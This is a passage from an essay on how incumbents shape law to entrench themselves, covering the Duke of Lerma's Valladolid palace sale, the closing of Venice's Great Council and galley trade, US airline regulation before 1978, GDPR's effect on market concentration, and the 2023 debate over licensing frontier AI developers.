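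His defence of obedience weakens it further. Medrano says subjects must obey in everything that doesn't contradict divine or natural law, even when a command seems unjust, and "should not judge their judges". He adds that bad rulers may be God's punishment for the people's sins. In his view, only the prince should judge his councillors, and private citizens shouldn't try to discover a prince's secret intentions. But he distinguishes oligarchy from aristocracy by what the rulers intend, so a subject who followed his advice might live under an oligarchy without being entitled to find out.

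The king, at least, could still remove selfish ministers. Medrano also attacks flattery and nepotism, and insists that justice take no account of friendship, kinship or wealth. These are serious limits on a minister if the king enforces them. But Medrano also defends the *valido*, the royal favourite who governed in the king's name. Every great prince, he writes, has had a faithful friend with more authority than anyone else, to moderate his passions and tell him the truth. One of his examples is Callisthenes, who served Alexander the Great. This is an odd choice, because Callisthenes died after Alexander had him arrested.

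Juan's dedication goes further, praising the concentration of power in one minister at the start of a book that recommends mixed government. He tells Lerma that a ship with two captains is in danger even without a storm, and that a second sun would burn the earth. The Flemish scholar Justus Lipsius had used almost the same images in 1589, in a passage that Carrasco Martínez quotes, to argue that a state needs one ruler. Lipsius's single pilot was the monarch, but Juan writes that the king has appointed Lerma captain, soul and sun.

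Philip III allowed Lerma to sign royal orders in his name without a secretary. This caused enough trouble that from 1618 no royal order was valid unless a secretary countersigned it. The rule was modest, but it stopped a favourite from issuing orders alone, which Medrano's appeals to virtue did not.

### The Duke of Lerma's palace

Medrano tells a story from Valladolid, a city in Old Castile, to show how just Philip III is. The king wanted to build a passage for his own convenience, and it had to go through a small room in a poor baker's house. He asked the baker's permission and rewarded him generously. Medrano doesn't mention his patron's property dealings in the same city.

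The court had been in Madrid since 1561. On the night of 10 January 1601 the king announced that it would move to Valladolid, where he had no palace. The best substitute was a house that Francisco de los Cobos, secretary to Charles V, had begun in the 1520s, apparently to lodge the royal family. It had separate courtyards for the households of the king and the queen. Pérez Gil (2023), in *El Palacio Real y la herencia cortesana en Valladolid*, finds that Lerma secured the title to this house only hours before the king decreed the move. He had spent months in litigation to release it from an entail, which legally kept it in the family of the marquis of Camarasa.

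During 1601 Lerma bought all the remaining buildings on the block except a church, and about five hundred workmen and artists turned them into one residence under the royal architect. In *El palacio de los Condes de Fuensaldaña en Valladolid*, Pérez Gil (2004) dates two of the transactions. On 24 May Lerma bought the count of Fuensaldaña's houses for 8,000 ducats. On 11 December he sold the palace to the king, but kept the Fuensaldaña houses and a convent he had founded next to them.

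According to Pérez Gil, Lerma got back everything he had spent. Much of that money had come from the king, through grants such as annuities on the revenue of salt works, so the king had helped to pay for the palace before he bought it. He also made Lerma its hereditary governor, with a salary of 1,200 ducats a year. From January 1602 the royal building accounts paid for fireplaces, a staircase and a fountain ornament in the quarters that Lerma had kept for himself.

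The timing makes this look like speculation. Lerma had also made himself sole patron of the convent of San Pablo, opposite the palace, in 1600. But the same master builders worked for Lerma and the king, and Lerma may have been buying and rebuilding on the king's behalf from the start. By March 1601 the chronicler Luis Cabrera de Córdoba had heard that the king would move into Lerma's houses. Pérez Gil leaves the question open, though he describes the terms of the sale as heavily one-sided. He also thinks the court's move can be explained without greed. The king's reported reasons included reviving Old Castile and escaping the sins of Madrid, and some contemporaries suspected a plan to separate him from the influence of his grandmother María. Lerma certainly played a large part in the move, whatever his motive.

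Lerma's case meets the first of the four conditions only narrowly, because what he held was the one house in the city that suited the court. It meets the second if a royal order counts as law, since he helped shape the decision. The third is doubtful, because the move made housing scarcer by bringing in people who needed it but did not forbid anyone to build or buy. The case meets the fourth more clearly. Lerma already ran the king's private chamber and stables, and the sale gave him and his heirs a home inside the palace, from which, as Pérez Gil notes, he could control the king's movements.

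### How a decision can enrich someone it doesn't name

The move raised the value of other people's property too. Pérez Gil cites estimates that Valladolid grew from about 40,000 people to more than 60,000. Cabrera reported that by the summer of 1601 houses had run short and living there cost half as much again as in Madrid. Owners did not keep all of this gain, because official measures worked against anyone who hoped to profit from the shortage. In September the crown imposed rent controls, and many householders had to give up part of their homes to newcomers. The authorities excused new houses from this duty to encourage building.

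Suppose, with invented figures, that a house earns 100 ducats a year and buyers pay twenty times the rent, or 2,000 ducats. If the court arrives for good, the rent will double and the house will be worth 4,000. Buyers who see one chance in four of this will pay 2,500. A minister who knows that the move is certain can buy at that price and gain 1,500 ducats when the king announces it. The order need only name the city, and a neighbour who bought his house years earlier gains even more, so the owners as a group seem to have benefited by chance. The minister's advantage is that he knows the decision, or makes it, before he buys. An investigator could not detect this from the wording of the order and would have to compare the date of the purchase with the date of the decision.

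The gain also depends on how long people expect the decision to last. If the court stays for only five years and the rent then returns to 100 ducats, the extra rent totals 500 ducats, worth about 430 at the start at 5% interest. A buyer who paid 4,000 for the house would lose heavily. Lerma sold eleven months after the announcement.

The court left Valladolid after five years. Its move there had reduced Madrid's population from more than 83,000 in 1600 to 26,000 in 1605, and Madrid campaigned hard to get it back. The king ordered its return in January 1606, and Valladolid then suffered a collapse of its own. Popular accounts such as The Making of Madrid's *The Duque de Lerma* say that Lerma bought property in Madrid, suggested this move too, and then sold the property to the crown. That may be true, but the Valladolid deeds are not evidence for it, and Pérez Gil credits the return to Madrid's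 own efforts.

Lerma's privileges in Valladolid continued after the court left. His successors as governors appointed deputies to do the work. His quarters gradually came to be treated as part of the royal palace. But Pérez Gil finds that in 1764, after part of them had fallen into ruin, the king's administrators still described them as belonging to the duke's heirs.

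## How Venetian merchants closed their council and their trade

Three centuries before Medrano called Venice an aristocracy, the city had no legal nobility. It had an elected head of state, the doge, and from 1172 a parliament called the Great Council, in which families that grew rich overseas could expect to win seats. By 1323 a man could join only if his father and grandfather had sat there, and in the same decade the state began to reserve its most profitable trading voyages for nobles. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, the economists Puga and Trefler (2014) argue that a group of very rich merchants made both changes to protect themselves from competition. Unlike Aristotle's Sparta, Venice left membership lists and contracts, which Puga and Trefler use to support part of their argument with numbers.

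### A contract for people without capital

A ship that left Venice for Constantinople in March could return by July and double the money invested. It could also sink, meet pirates or arrive after the market had closed. This trade needed a great deal of capital, which its owners could not watch once the ship had sailed.

The colleganza was a contract that dealt with these problems. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied money or goods, and a travelling merchant took them abroad to trade and brought back the proceeds. Usually the investor received three-quarters of the profit and the merchant a quarter. If the voyage lost money, the investor bore the loss, up to the amount he had put in.

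In August 1199 Zaccaria Stagnario took an investor's 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Constantinople. If he doubled the money, the investor would get back the 300 pounds and another 225, and Stagnario would keep 75 without having invested anything. By 1207 Stagnario, the grandson of a slave, held public office among the Venetians in Constantinople and was financing other men's voyages. When he returned to Venice, he joined the city's elite.

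To see how common such a rise was, Puga and Trefler used the lists of Great Council members that survive for about twenty annual sessions between 1261 and 1296. They sorted the 8,178 legible names into families. In the earliest three sessions, 162 families held seats, and 21 of them held half the seats. By 1293–96, 47 of the 162 had no seats left, and 50 new families held 13% of the council. The Caroso, who had no seats in the first sessions, now ranked 28th. The Falier, an old family that had produced two doges, fell from 6th to 17th.

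Several of the new families appear in surviving trade contracts, so they were certainly merchants, but it is less certain that the colleganza made them rich. The Nicola, for example, appear as investors, so they already had money by then.

### From annual election to inheritance

Before the closing (*serrata* in Italian), a small board of nominators chose a hundred council members each autumn, and others sat because of offices they held. In October 1286 the heads of the Forty, a smaller council within the government, proposed to admit only men whose forefathers had sat on the city's councils, with exceptions for outsiders who won special approval. The doge's proposal to keep the existing custom won by 82 votes to 48, with ten abstentions. Another attempt at reform failed in March 1296. Kohl's edition of these laws, *The Serrata of the Greater Council of Venice, 1282-1323* (2014), appears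 in Knapton, Law and Smith (2014), *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance*.

The law that finally passed, on 28 February 1297, was fairly mild. Anyone who had sat in the Great Council during the previous four years kept his place if 12 of the Forty voted for him. An outsider needed the same 12 votes, but three electors had to nominate him first. The law was hard to repeal, since that took the votes of five of the doge's six councillors, 25 of the Forty and two-thirds of the Great Council. Over the next 26 years, further laws made it steadily harder for new men to enter.

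| Year | What a new man needed |
|---|---|
| 1297 | Nomination by the electors, then 12 votes in the Forty |
| 1300 | Prior approval by a majority of the Forty, with at least 20 present |
| 1307 | Prior approval by five ducal councillors and 25 of the Forty |
| 1310 | Five councillors, 30 of the Forty and a majority of the Great Council |
| 1315 | The same, but with two-thirds of the Great Council |
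| 1319 | Proof that an ancestor on his father's side had sat in the council |
| 1323 | A father and grandfather who had sat in the council |

By the end of this process Venice had reached the stage of oligarchy in Aristotle's scheme where sons succeed their fathers in office. Families also left the council less often. Puga and Trefler calculate that the rate of departure fell from 1.2% a year before the closing to 0.14% a year after 1323.

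### The galleys

Galleys carried the most valuable goods, such as silk, spices and bullion. Private owners had run most of the galleys, but between 1321 and 1329 the state took over the convoys. It chose the destinations and sailing dates and auctioned the use of its own galleys for each voyage. Only nobles could bid. The system became permanent on the routes to Greece, Constantinople and the Black Sea in 1329, and later spread to the western Mediterranean and Flanders.

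A law of 1324 also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their wealth as assessed for tax. Only the very wealthy paid this tax, so the law shut out poor men who hoped to rise as Stagnario had. The law had other purposes, including preventing tax evasion, and the office that enforced it closed within a year. The government revived the office in 1331–38 and again in 1361–63.

To find out who still took part, Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents and identified 381 colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. They counted a merchant as noble if his family sat in the Great Council at any time from 1261 to 1323, and as a commoner otherwise.

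| Period | Surviving contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1240 | 207 | 45% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

The contracts are weaker evidence than the fall from 51% to 3% suggests. None survive from 1262 to 1309, and different notaries may have served different kinds of client. One notary, the priest Felice de Merlis, worked before and after 1324. Commoners took part in 7 of his 44 contracts from 1317 to 1323 and in 1 of his 34 afterwards. Those 34 appear to be all the contracts that survive from the later period, so the 3% describes one man's clients. If the eight contracts with commoners had fallen at random among his 78, the later group would have had one or none about 6% of the time, so the drop in his contracts is decent but not overwhelming evidence that commoners were excluded.

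The timing also suggests that the wealth limit was not the only reason so few commoners appear in the contracts. No office enforced the limit from 1325 to 1330, yet only 1 of the 19 contracts from those years includes commoners. The new galley system may explain this, or nobles may already have preferred to deal with one another.

Commoners continued to trade in Venice. Carotenuto (2025), in *Trade, Traders, and Institutions in Late Medieval Venice (1291-1421)*, collected references to privately owned ships in notarial and court records and found that people of every social class owned vessels, though they invested very different amounts. Foreigners traded in the city too, often in partnership with Venetians. In Carotenuto's account, Venice regulated commerce without dictating it. Puga and Trefler accept that commoners went on trading, mostly in bulk goods on less profitable routes. The noble-only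 galley auctions therefore closed the richest part of the trade to commoners, but historians disagree about how much of the city's commerce the galleys carried.

Most nobles eventually lost that part as well. A galley's cargo was often worth more than 150,000 ducats in the early fifteenth century, and families increasingly raised the money from brothers and in-laws instead of through colleganza contracts. By 1445–52, the winning bidder's family held on average 56% of the shares in a galley. Between 1495 and 1529, twelve families held half of all the shares. Control of a convoy also made it easier to fix prices. In 1506 Michiel da Lezze told his son, who was running a galley, to join the other operators in forcing down the price of wool in Valencia. The operators colluded again in Venice to sell the wool at a high price.

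Puga and Trefler traced 6,959 marriages between noble families from 1400 to 1599 and measured how well each family was connected to other well-connected families. In the fifteenth century, all twelve leading galley families ranked in the top tenth on this measure. Every family in that tenth had been in the top quarter by council seats before the closing. The Tron and the Venier had also held many seats, but they gradually lost their place in the galley trade.

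### The four conditions in Venice

Venice meets the second condition, that the few shape the law, about as fully as any case could, because council members voted on who could join them. It meets the third condition on the galley routes, where the law barred commoners from the auction.

The first condition is more complicated. In the 1290s rich merchants had capital that poorer ones needed, but many rich merchants were competing to invest it. After the 1320s people also needed permission to bid for a galley, and the nobles' own government made that permission scarce. The nobles' power over the law came before the scarcity, which reverses the order in the classical claim.

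There is some evidence for the fourth condition, that the gain brings more say over the law. In the fourteenth century, as few as 20 families controlled the Council of Ten, the secretive body that policed political dissent. The state could requisition galleys for war, but after 1500 the families that ran them increasingly evaded its demands. But poor nobles had votes in the Great Council and sometimes beat the rich. In 1367, on the fifth vote, they passed a law requiring the council to approve every candidate for a government job, despite strong opposition from the richest families. Puga and Trefler show that the same families led in politics, marriage and trade over a very long period, but they don't link galley profits to particular votes.

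### A larger ruling class

The historian Frederic Lane called his essay on these events *The enlargement of the great council of Venice* because the council grew. It had 415 members on average between 1261 and 1296 and about 950 by 1323, according to an estimate based on the votes cast in two elections. Of the 257 families in it by then, 107 had held no seats just before the closing, and 76 of those appear on none of the surviving lists from 1261 onwards. The law of 1297 also gave the 50 families that had arrived since the 1260s the same protection as the oldest houses, which suggests that the established families were not trying to drive out the newcomers.

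Puga and Trefler reply that the enlargement helped make the closure possible. In their mathematical model, a revolt succeeds if the people harmed by a new law are stronger than the members of the council, who are fewer but control the state's weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one member is as strong as three outsiders and that members make up 20% of the population, which gives them a strength of 60. Closing the council mainly harms people of middling wealth who hoped to enter it. If they are 50% of the population, their strength is 50 and the members can defeat them. Closing trade harms everybody outside the council, so the members would face a strength of 80 and lose. If they first admit enough rich outsiders to raise their share of the population to 25%, their strength rises to 75. This equals the strength of the remaining 75%, and in the model a tie is enough to defeat a revolt.

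This fits the order of events, since the council admitted most of the new families by 1310 and the trade laws followed in the 1320s. It also fits the fact that none of the families admitted during the closing became important in the marriage network and that they had little part in the galley trade. But the two economists designed the model with Venice in mind, so the fit shows only that their explanation is coherent. The enlargement Lane describes is also compatible with the closure they describe, because a council can admit many families and then stop admitting more.

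### Peace and prosperity

The closing may also have been an attempt to keep the peace, since a family with a permanent seat had less reason to fight over the annual elections. COVE's *The Serrata of the Great Council* places it after riots in 1266 and 1275, at a time when other Italian cities were also trying to end decades of unrest. Florence set up a guild-based republic, while Padua and Ferrara accepted the rule of one man.

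Decades of violence followed the closing of the council. In 1300 a commoner called Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the council chamber while armed supporters waited outside, and the government hung their bodies in St Mark's Square. In June 1310 a group of nobles led by Bajamonte Tiepolo attempted an armed coup, after which the government set up the Council of Ten. Historians disagree about whether the rebels of 1310 were fighting the closing or pursuing private and family quarrels. The violence ended only after 1355, when a doge tried and failed to overthrow the Great Council. The republic lasted until 1797.

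Venice also stayed rich for a long time. In 1409 five galleys left for Flanders with goods worth 460,000 ducats. By the mid-sixteenth century, industries such as wool, glass and printing had overtaken shipping as the city's main source of income. Venice's stability and wealth show that entrenchment doesn't always ruin a city quickly. But the laws may still have harmed the people they excluded, and long stability is also what rulers would hope to get from successful entrenchment.

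Puga and Trefler blame the closing for part of the move away from the sea. But Venice was also fighting repeated wars with Genoa, and by Carotenuto's figures its population fell from about 110,000 in 1300 to 65,000 in 1363, mainly because of plague. Nobody can measure how much the laws themselves increased inequality, because we can't observe what would have happened if the council had stayed open, and the only systematic record of wealth is a tax register of 1379.

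Motive is just as hard to establish. The surviving minute of the 1286 vote gives totals but no names, and the law of 1297 gives neither, so these documents don't show whether the families that were losing seats were the ones that voted to close the council.

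## What airline licensing and European privacy law did to competition

Venice's nobles could reserve the best trade for themselves because they were the legislature. A modern company has to get its advantages from politicians who also answer to other people, and economists have described several ways it might do so. American air travel after 1938 and European personal data after 2018 provide enough figures to test these explanations.

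### Why an industry might want regulation

The best-known explanation comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can compel people, which even the richest company cannot do. An industry can ask the state for money, limits on new rivals, fixed prices, or measures against substitutes, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine.

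Stigler thought that industries would usually rather have limits on entry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He estimated that America's quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners just as well if they had not had to share it with anyone who built a refinery.

Voters put up with this because each of them lost so little. Five billion dollars came to about $25 per American at the time, and hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25. The refiners had good reason to study it and to help elect politicians who agreed with them.

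Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. He expected states to set stricter weight limits on trucks where railways made short journeys, since trucks competed best over short distances, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. These factors and road quality explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks in the early 1930s, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. When he tried to explain why some states licensed eleven occupations earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. He also noted that politics can favour small firms. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

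A firm can also profit from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors. A firm that does this loses money first and may never recover it. But when rivals' costs go up, they produce less and the price rises, so the large firm gains immediately, even if no rival closes. A compulsory product standard that raises rivals' costs may cost the large firm almost nothing.

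Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by *m*. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by approximately

*m* ÷ [1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*)]

Here *s* is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by *e*% and the small firms expand their output by *f*%. With a 60% share, *e* = 1 and *f* = 2, a $9 increase in the small firms' costs raises the price by $4. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. If customers can easily do without the product, *e* is large and the price hardly rises, so the strategy is much less attractive.

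This formula applies to costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the early theory concentrated on these. A fixed cost, like the $20 million compliance bill in the opening section, doesn't make it more expensive to serve the next customer. It helps a large firm mainly by causing some smaller ones to leave the market or never enter it.

A rule that benefits a few companies is easier to pass if somebody else supports it on principle. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the standard example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Both groups support laws that close bars on Sundays, Baptists because they disapprove of drinking and bootleggers because they want to sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers are shut. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, he was surprised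 to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. But the bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol, and a rule that benefits a company may still be a good one.

### No new trunk airlines in forty years

In the 1930s, American airlines were losing money and asked for regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 put them under an agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). To fly between states, an airline now needed a board certificate that named the places it could serve, and the board had to approve its fares.

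To get a certificate, a new airline had to show not only that it was safe and well financed but also that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service. Airlines already in business received certificates for their existing routes. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, count sixteen of these "trunk" airlines, which flew the main national routes. Over the next forty years the board admitted no new trunk airlines, although passenger traffic grew by 14–16% a year. Mergers reduced the sixteen to eleven.

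The board did let in some smaller "local service" airlines after the Second World War, but mostly confined them to routes that fed passengers to the trunk airlines. In 1978 they still carried less than a tenth of domestic traffic. The board also protected the trunk airlines from one another by requiring a newcomer to a route to show that it wouldn't harm the airline already there. In 1958, one airline had at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the hundred busiest routes, and two airlines together had at least 90% on another 57.

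The board also discouraged price competition. It usually rejected discounts, and it refused to let airlines with older, slower planes charge less than those with new ones. Kaplan and Graham, economists on the board's staff, wrote in *Airline Deregulation Is Working* that the board often awarded routes without trying to find out which airline could fly them most cheaply.

### What passengers paid inside one state

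The board had no authority over airlines that stayed within one state, so researchers could compare the fares it regulated with fares it didn't. Nobody has a similar comparison for Venice. In 1965 the lawyer Michael Levine found that the lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only in California, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco in the same type of turboprop. The California route was 59 miles shorter, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

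Senator Edward Kennedy gave similar figures in a published debate, *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977). A flight from Dallas to San Antonio cost $41 at the board's fare and between $15 and $25 on an airline that flew only in Texas. Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, objected that the local airlines made short flights and didn't have to serve food. But he put the cost of food at about $4, or 2% of a ticket, which is too little to explain the gap.

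Kennedy had a better explanation. Pacific Southwest fitted 158 seats into a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, while American fitted 121 seats into the same plane and filled 55%. Pacific Southwest therefore carried about 95 passengers a flight and American about 67, although most of a flight's costs were the same.

The few unregulated routes might still have been unrepresentative, so the economist Theodore Keeler built a model of airline costs to estimate what the trunk airlines would have charged without regulation. The model predicted fares on the unregulated routes to within about 3%. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked and extended this work in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977). GAO estimated that fares from 1969 to 1974 were between 22% and 52% too high on an annual average, which cost passengers $1.4–1.8 billion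 a year. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, put the excess at as much as 50–100%.

The GAO warned that its figures were only a guide to the size of the savings. Planes would also have been more crowded, and some routes might have had fewer flights, but passengers never had the chance to accept those drawbacks in exchange for cheaper seats.

### Where the airlines' money went

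The high fares did not make the airlines very profitable. John Robson, who chaired the board from 1975 to 1977, cited American's in-flight magazine, which said that in 25 years the industry had only once earned the 12% return the board allowed.

Airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed on service. They added flights, because the airline with the most departures attracted a disproportionate share of the passengers, and they spent money on meals and films. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full, whereas planes on the unregulated California routes had been over 71% full in the early 1960s. When the board raised fares to help the airlines, they added still more flights, and their costs rose. Airline workers probably received some of the money too. Borenstein and Rose cite estimates that regulation raised airline wages by a modest 10–15%.

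The airlines had a strong legal privilege, but they wasted much of the money it brought in, which left them less to spend on political influence. No airline could easily stop on its own, because it would have lost passengers to the others.

### Deregulation against the industry's wishes

Kennedy held hearings on the board in 1975 and drew national attention to the low fares in California and Texas. Robson began to approve discounts, and his successor, the economist Alfred Kahn, went much further. By 1977 Congress was considering bills to relax the controls on fares and entry, though not to abolish them. Kennedy expected airlines to be able to cut fares by about 35–55%, or raise them by 5–10%, without the board's approval. President Carter, former President Ford and many public interest groups supported such reform. Most of the large regulated airlines, their financial advisers and their unions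 opposed it.

Casey said in the 1977 debate that insurance companies would no longer finance new aircraft because they didn't know what Congress would do. Edwin Colodny, the president of Allegheny Airlines, predicted that a few large airlines would dominate the industry. But Lamar Muse, whose Southwest Airlines had operated in Texas outside the board's control, wanted "P-R-I-C-E" competition, as he spelled it out. The industry's opposition eventually splintered, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act by large majorities in October 1978. The act went further than the 1977 proposals by ending control of entry and fares by 1983, and the board closed at the start of 1985.

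Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, argued that Stigler's theory can't explain why a rich, well-organised industry lost to millions of passengers who mostly flew too rarely to care much about aviation policy. He proposed that Congress had tried to serve the public both when it regulated the airlines and when it deregulated them. In his account, legislators in 1938 had seen years of bankruptcies and sincerely believed that unrestrained competition would ruin a new industry. Later legislators corrected that mistake when evidence from California and Texas exposed it.

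Levine's account fits 1978 better than it fits the previous forty years. Whatever legislators believed in 1938, the airlines asked for protection and got it, and Levine himself thinks it doesn't matter whether they sincerely feared ruin or hoped for a cartel. Yandle argues instead that higher fuel prices, new aircraft and population shifts had changed the value of regulation. Borenstein and Rose find none of the usual explanations entirely satisfactory, partly because Congress deregulated trucking, natural gas and banking at around the same time. In any case, the trunk airlines' influence over the law kept newcomers out for four decades but did not survive a determined political campaign.

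Deregulation brought in many new airlines, but its effect on fares is hard to measure. Average fares per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by 2.0% a year in the decade after 1978, compared with 2.1% a year in the decade before. Borenstein and Rose also found that fares in 2011 were 26% lower than the board's old formula, updated for costs, would have produced. However, the formula assumes planes are 55% full, and by 2011 they were 83% full. Correcting for this removes the whole saving. But the correction assumes that planes would have been just as full under regulation, and half-empty planes had been one of the old system's main faults.

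### Privacy rules and the websites' suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It doesn't require a company to get a licence before starting a website or an app, but a company that handles personal data must have a legal basis such as consent, let people see their data, and report serious leaks. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore more than 4% of turnover, although regulators are supposed to keep fines proportionate.

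Most websites load software from outside vendors, which sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares, rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most market share.

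Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it and found much the same pattern. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively little, so its share increased.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg report that the drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared overall by the end of 2018. The effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that websites used fewer vendors when they feared enforcement and added them back when little enforcement followed. If so, stricter enforcement would have protected more people's data, but might also have kept the market more concentrated.

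### Apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so if half as many of them release apps, some of the apps that never appear would have become popular. Losing a third of apps can therefore harm consumers, even though many apps have almost no users. Using a model of how developers enter the market and how users choose apps, Janssen and co-authors estimate that the GDPR will reduce both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run.

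I trust the direction of this result more than its size. Google was also removing apps for breaking its rules, more than 700,000 of them in 2017 by its own count. Most apps in the store were available in Europe, so there is no clean comparison group. The long-run estimate comes from a model, because the data stop in 2019, and it leaves out the value of privacy.

Later studies measured the GDPR's effect on companies' costs and profits. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. The GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less processing than similar American firms, as if data had become about 20% more expensive. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies in 61 countries by how much they depended on European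 customers. Profits fell by 8% on average among companies exposed to the GDPR through those customers, and by nearly twice as much among small technology companies. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

### Benefits, and burdens on large firms

The law was meant to cause some of these losses, since a website that drops a vendor shares its visitors' data with one fewer company. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found that an intermediary serving online travel companies could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse tracking. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time and more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the industry's loss.

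The biggest fines have also gone to very large companies. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was only about 1% of Meta's annual revenue, but the regulator also ordered Meta to stop the transfers. Such an order would not have affected a small competitor that kept its data in Europe.

The large American technology companies did not write the GDPR for themselves either. They lobbied to weaken it, and some then coped with it better than their smaller rivals did. The GDPR therefore made entry harder, but it did not meet the condition that the few shape the law, at least not in the way Stigler described.

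### Refusing entry and making it expensive

The clearest difference between the two cases is whether a rich and competent newcomer could be kept out. Under the GDPR, such a company could hire lawyers, comply with the law and open for business. Before 1978, an airline could buy aircraft, hire pilots, pass every safety inspection and still have no right to fly between New York and Chicago, because the Civil Aeronautics Board could decide that the route already had enough airlines.

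A fixed cost also becomes less of a barrier as a company grows, or if suppliers start selling cheap compliance software, but neither helps a company that regulators have refused to license. This probably helps explain why the airline board admitted no trunk airlines, while developers kept launching apps under the GDPR, though far fewer.

But an authority can refuse licences without protecting the companies already in the market. Even while Southwest escaped the board's control by staying in Texas, it had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration that it could fly without endangering people. Congress kept those safety rules when it abolished the board's powers over routes and fares. Unlike the safety rules, the board's test of whether the public needed another airline gave existing airlines a reason to argue that a competent rival should be kept out.

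The US Food and Drug Administration can reject a medicine that isn't safe and effective, and proving that it is carries a large fixed cost. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022), which discusses the economist Sam Peltzman's work, gives drug approval as an example of a rule that may benefit the public on balance and still favour large, established firms over small innovators. It also cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to close. Dodd-Frank mostly made banking more expensive, whereas a drug company can pay for all its trials and still be refused approval. An AI developer could likewise pay to comply and still be refused a licence under some of the licensing proposals made since 2023.

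## Developers' calls for licences and government approval, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Unlike the loss-making airlines of the 1930s, he justified regulation by saying that AI could do great harm if it went wrong. He added that new rules shouldn't slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI.

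Two months later the policy researcher Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, made a detailed case for such rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought frontier models were harder to regulate than ordinary products because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers also can't reliably stop users from getting round a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have leaked. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report what they were building, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences, though they recognised that licensing could lead to regulatory capture.

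The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already objected in June, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so a regulator would have to monitor more and more people, eventually including some in other countries. They also thought licences could make AI more dangerous by concentrating the market. If most products ran on a few approved models, a flaw in one model would appear in thousands of products. They preferred to assume that bad actors would get capable models and to strengthen whatever those actors might attack.

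Their objection is strongest against an attempt to permanently prevent anyone from having dangerous models. Requiring approval could still be useful if it delayed the first few models with some new ability and gave other people a year to prepare. But the rule would then have to stop covering older abilities as they became common, and participants in the 2023 debate paid little attention to how a licence requirement might end.

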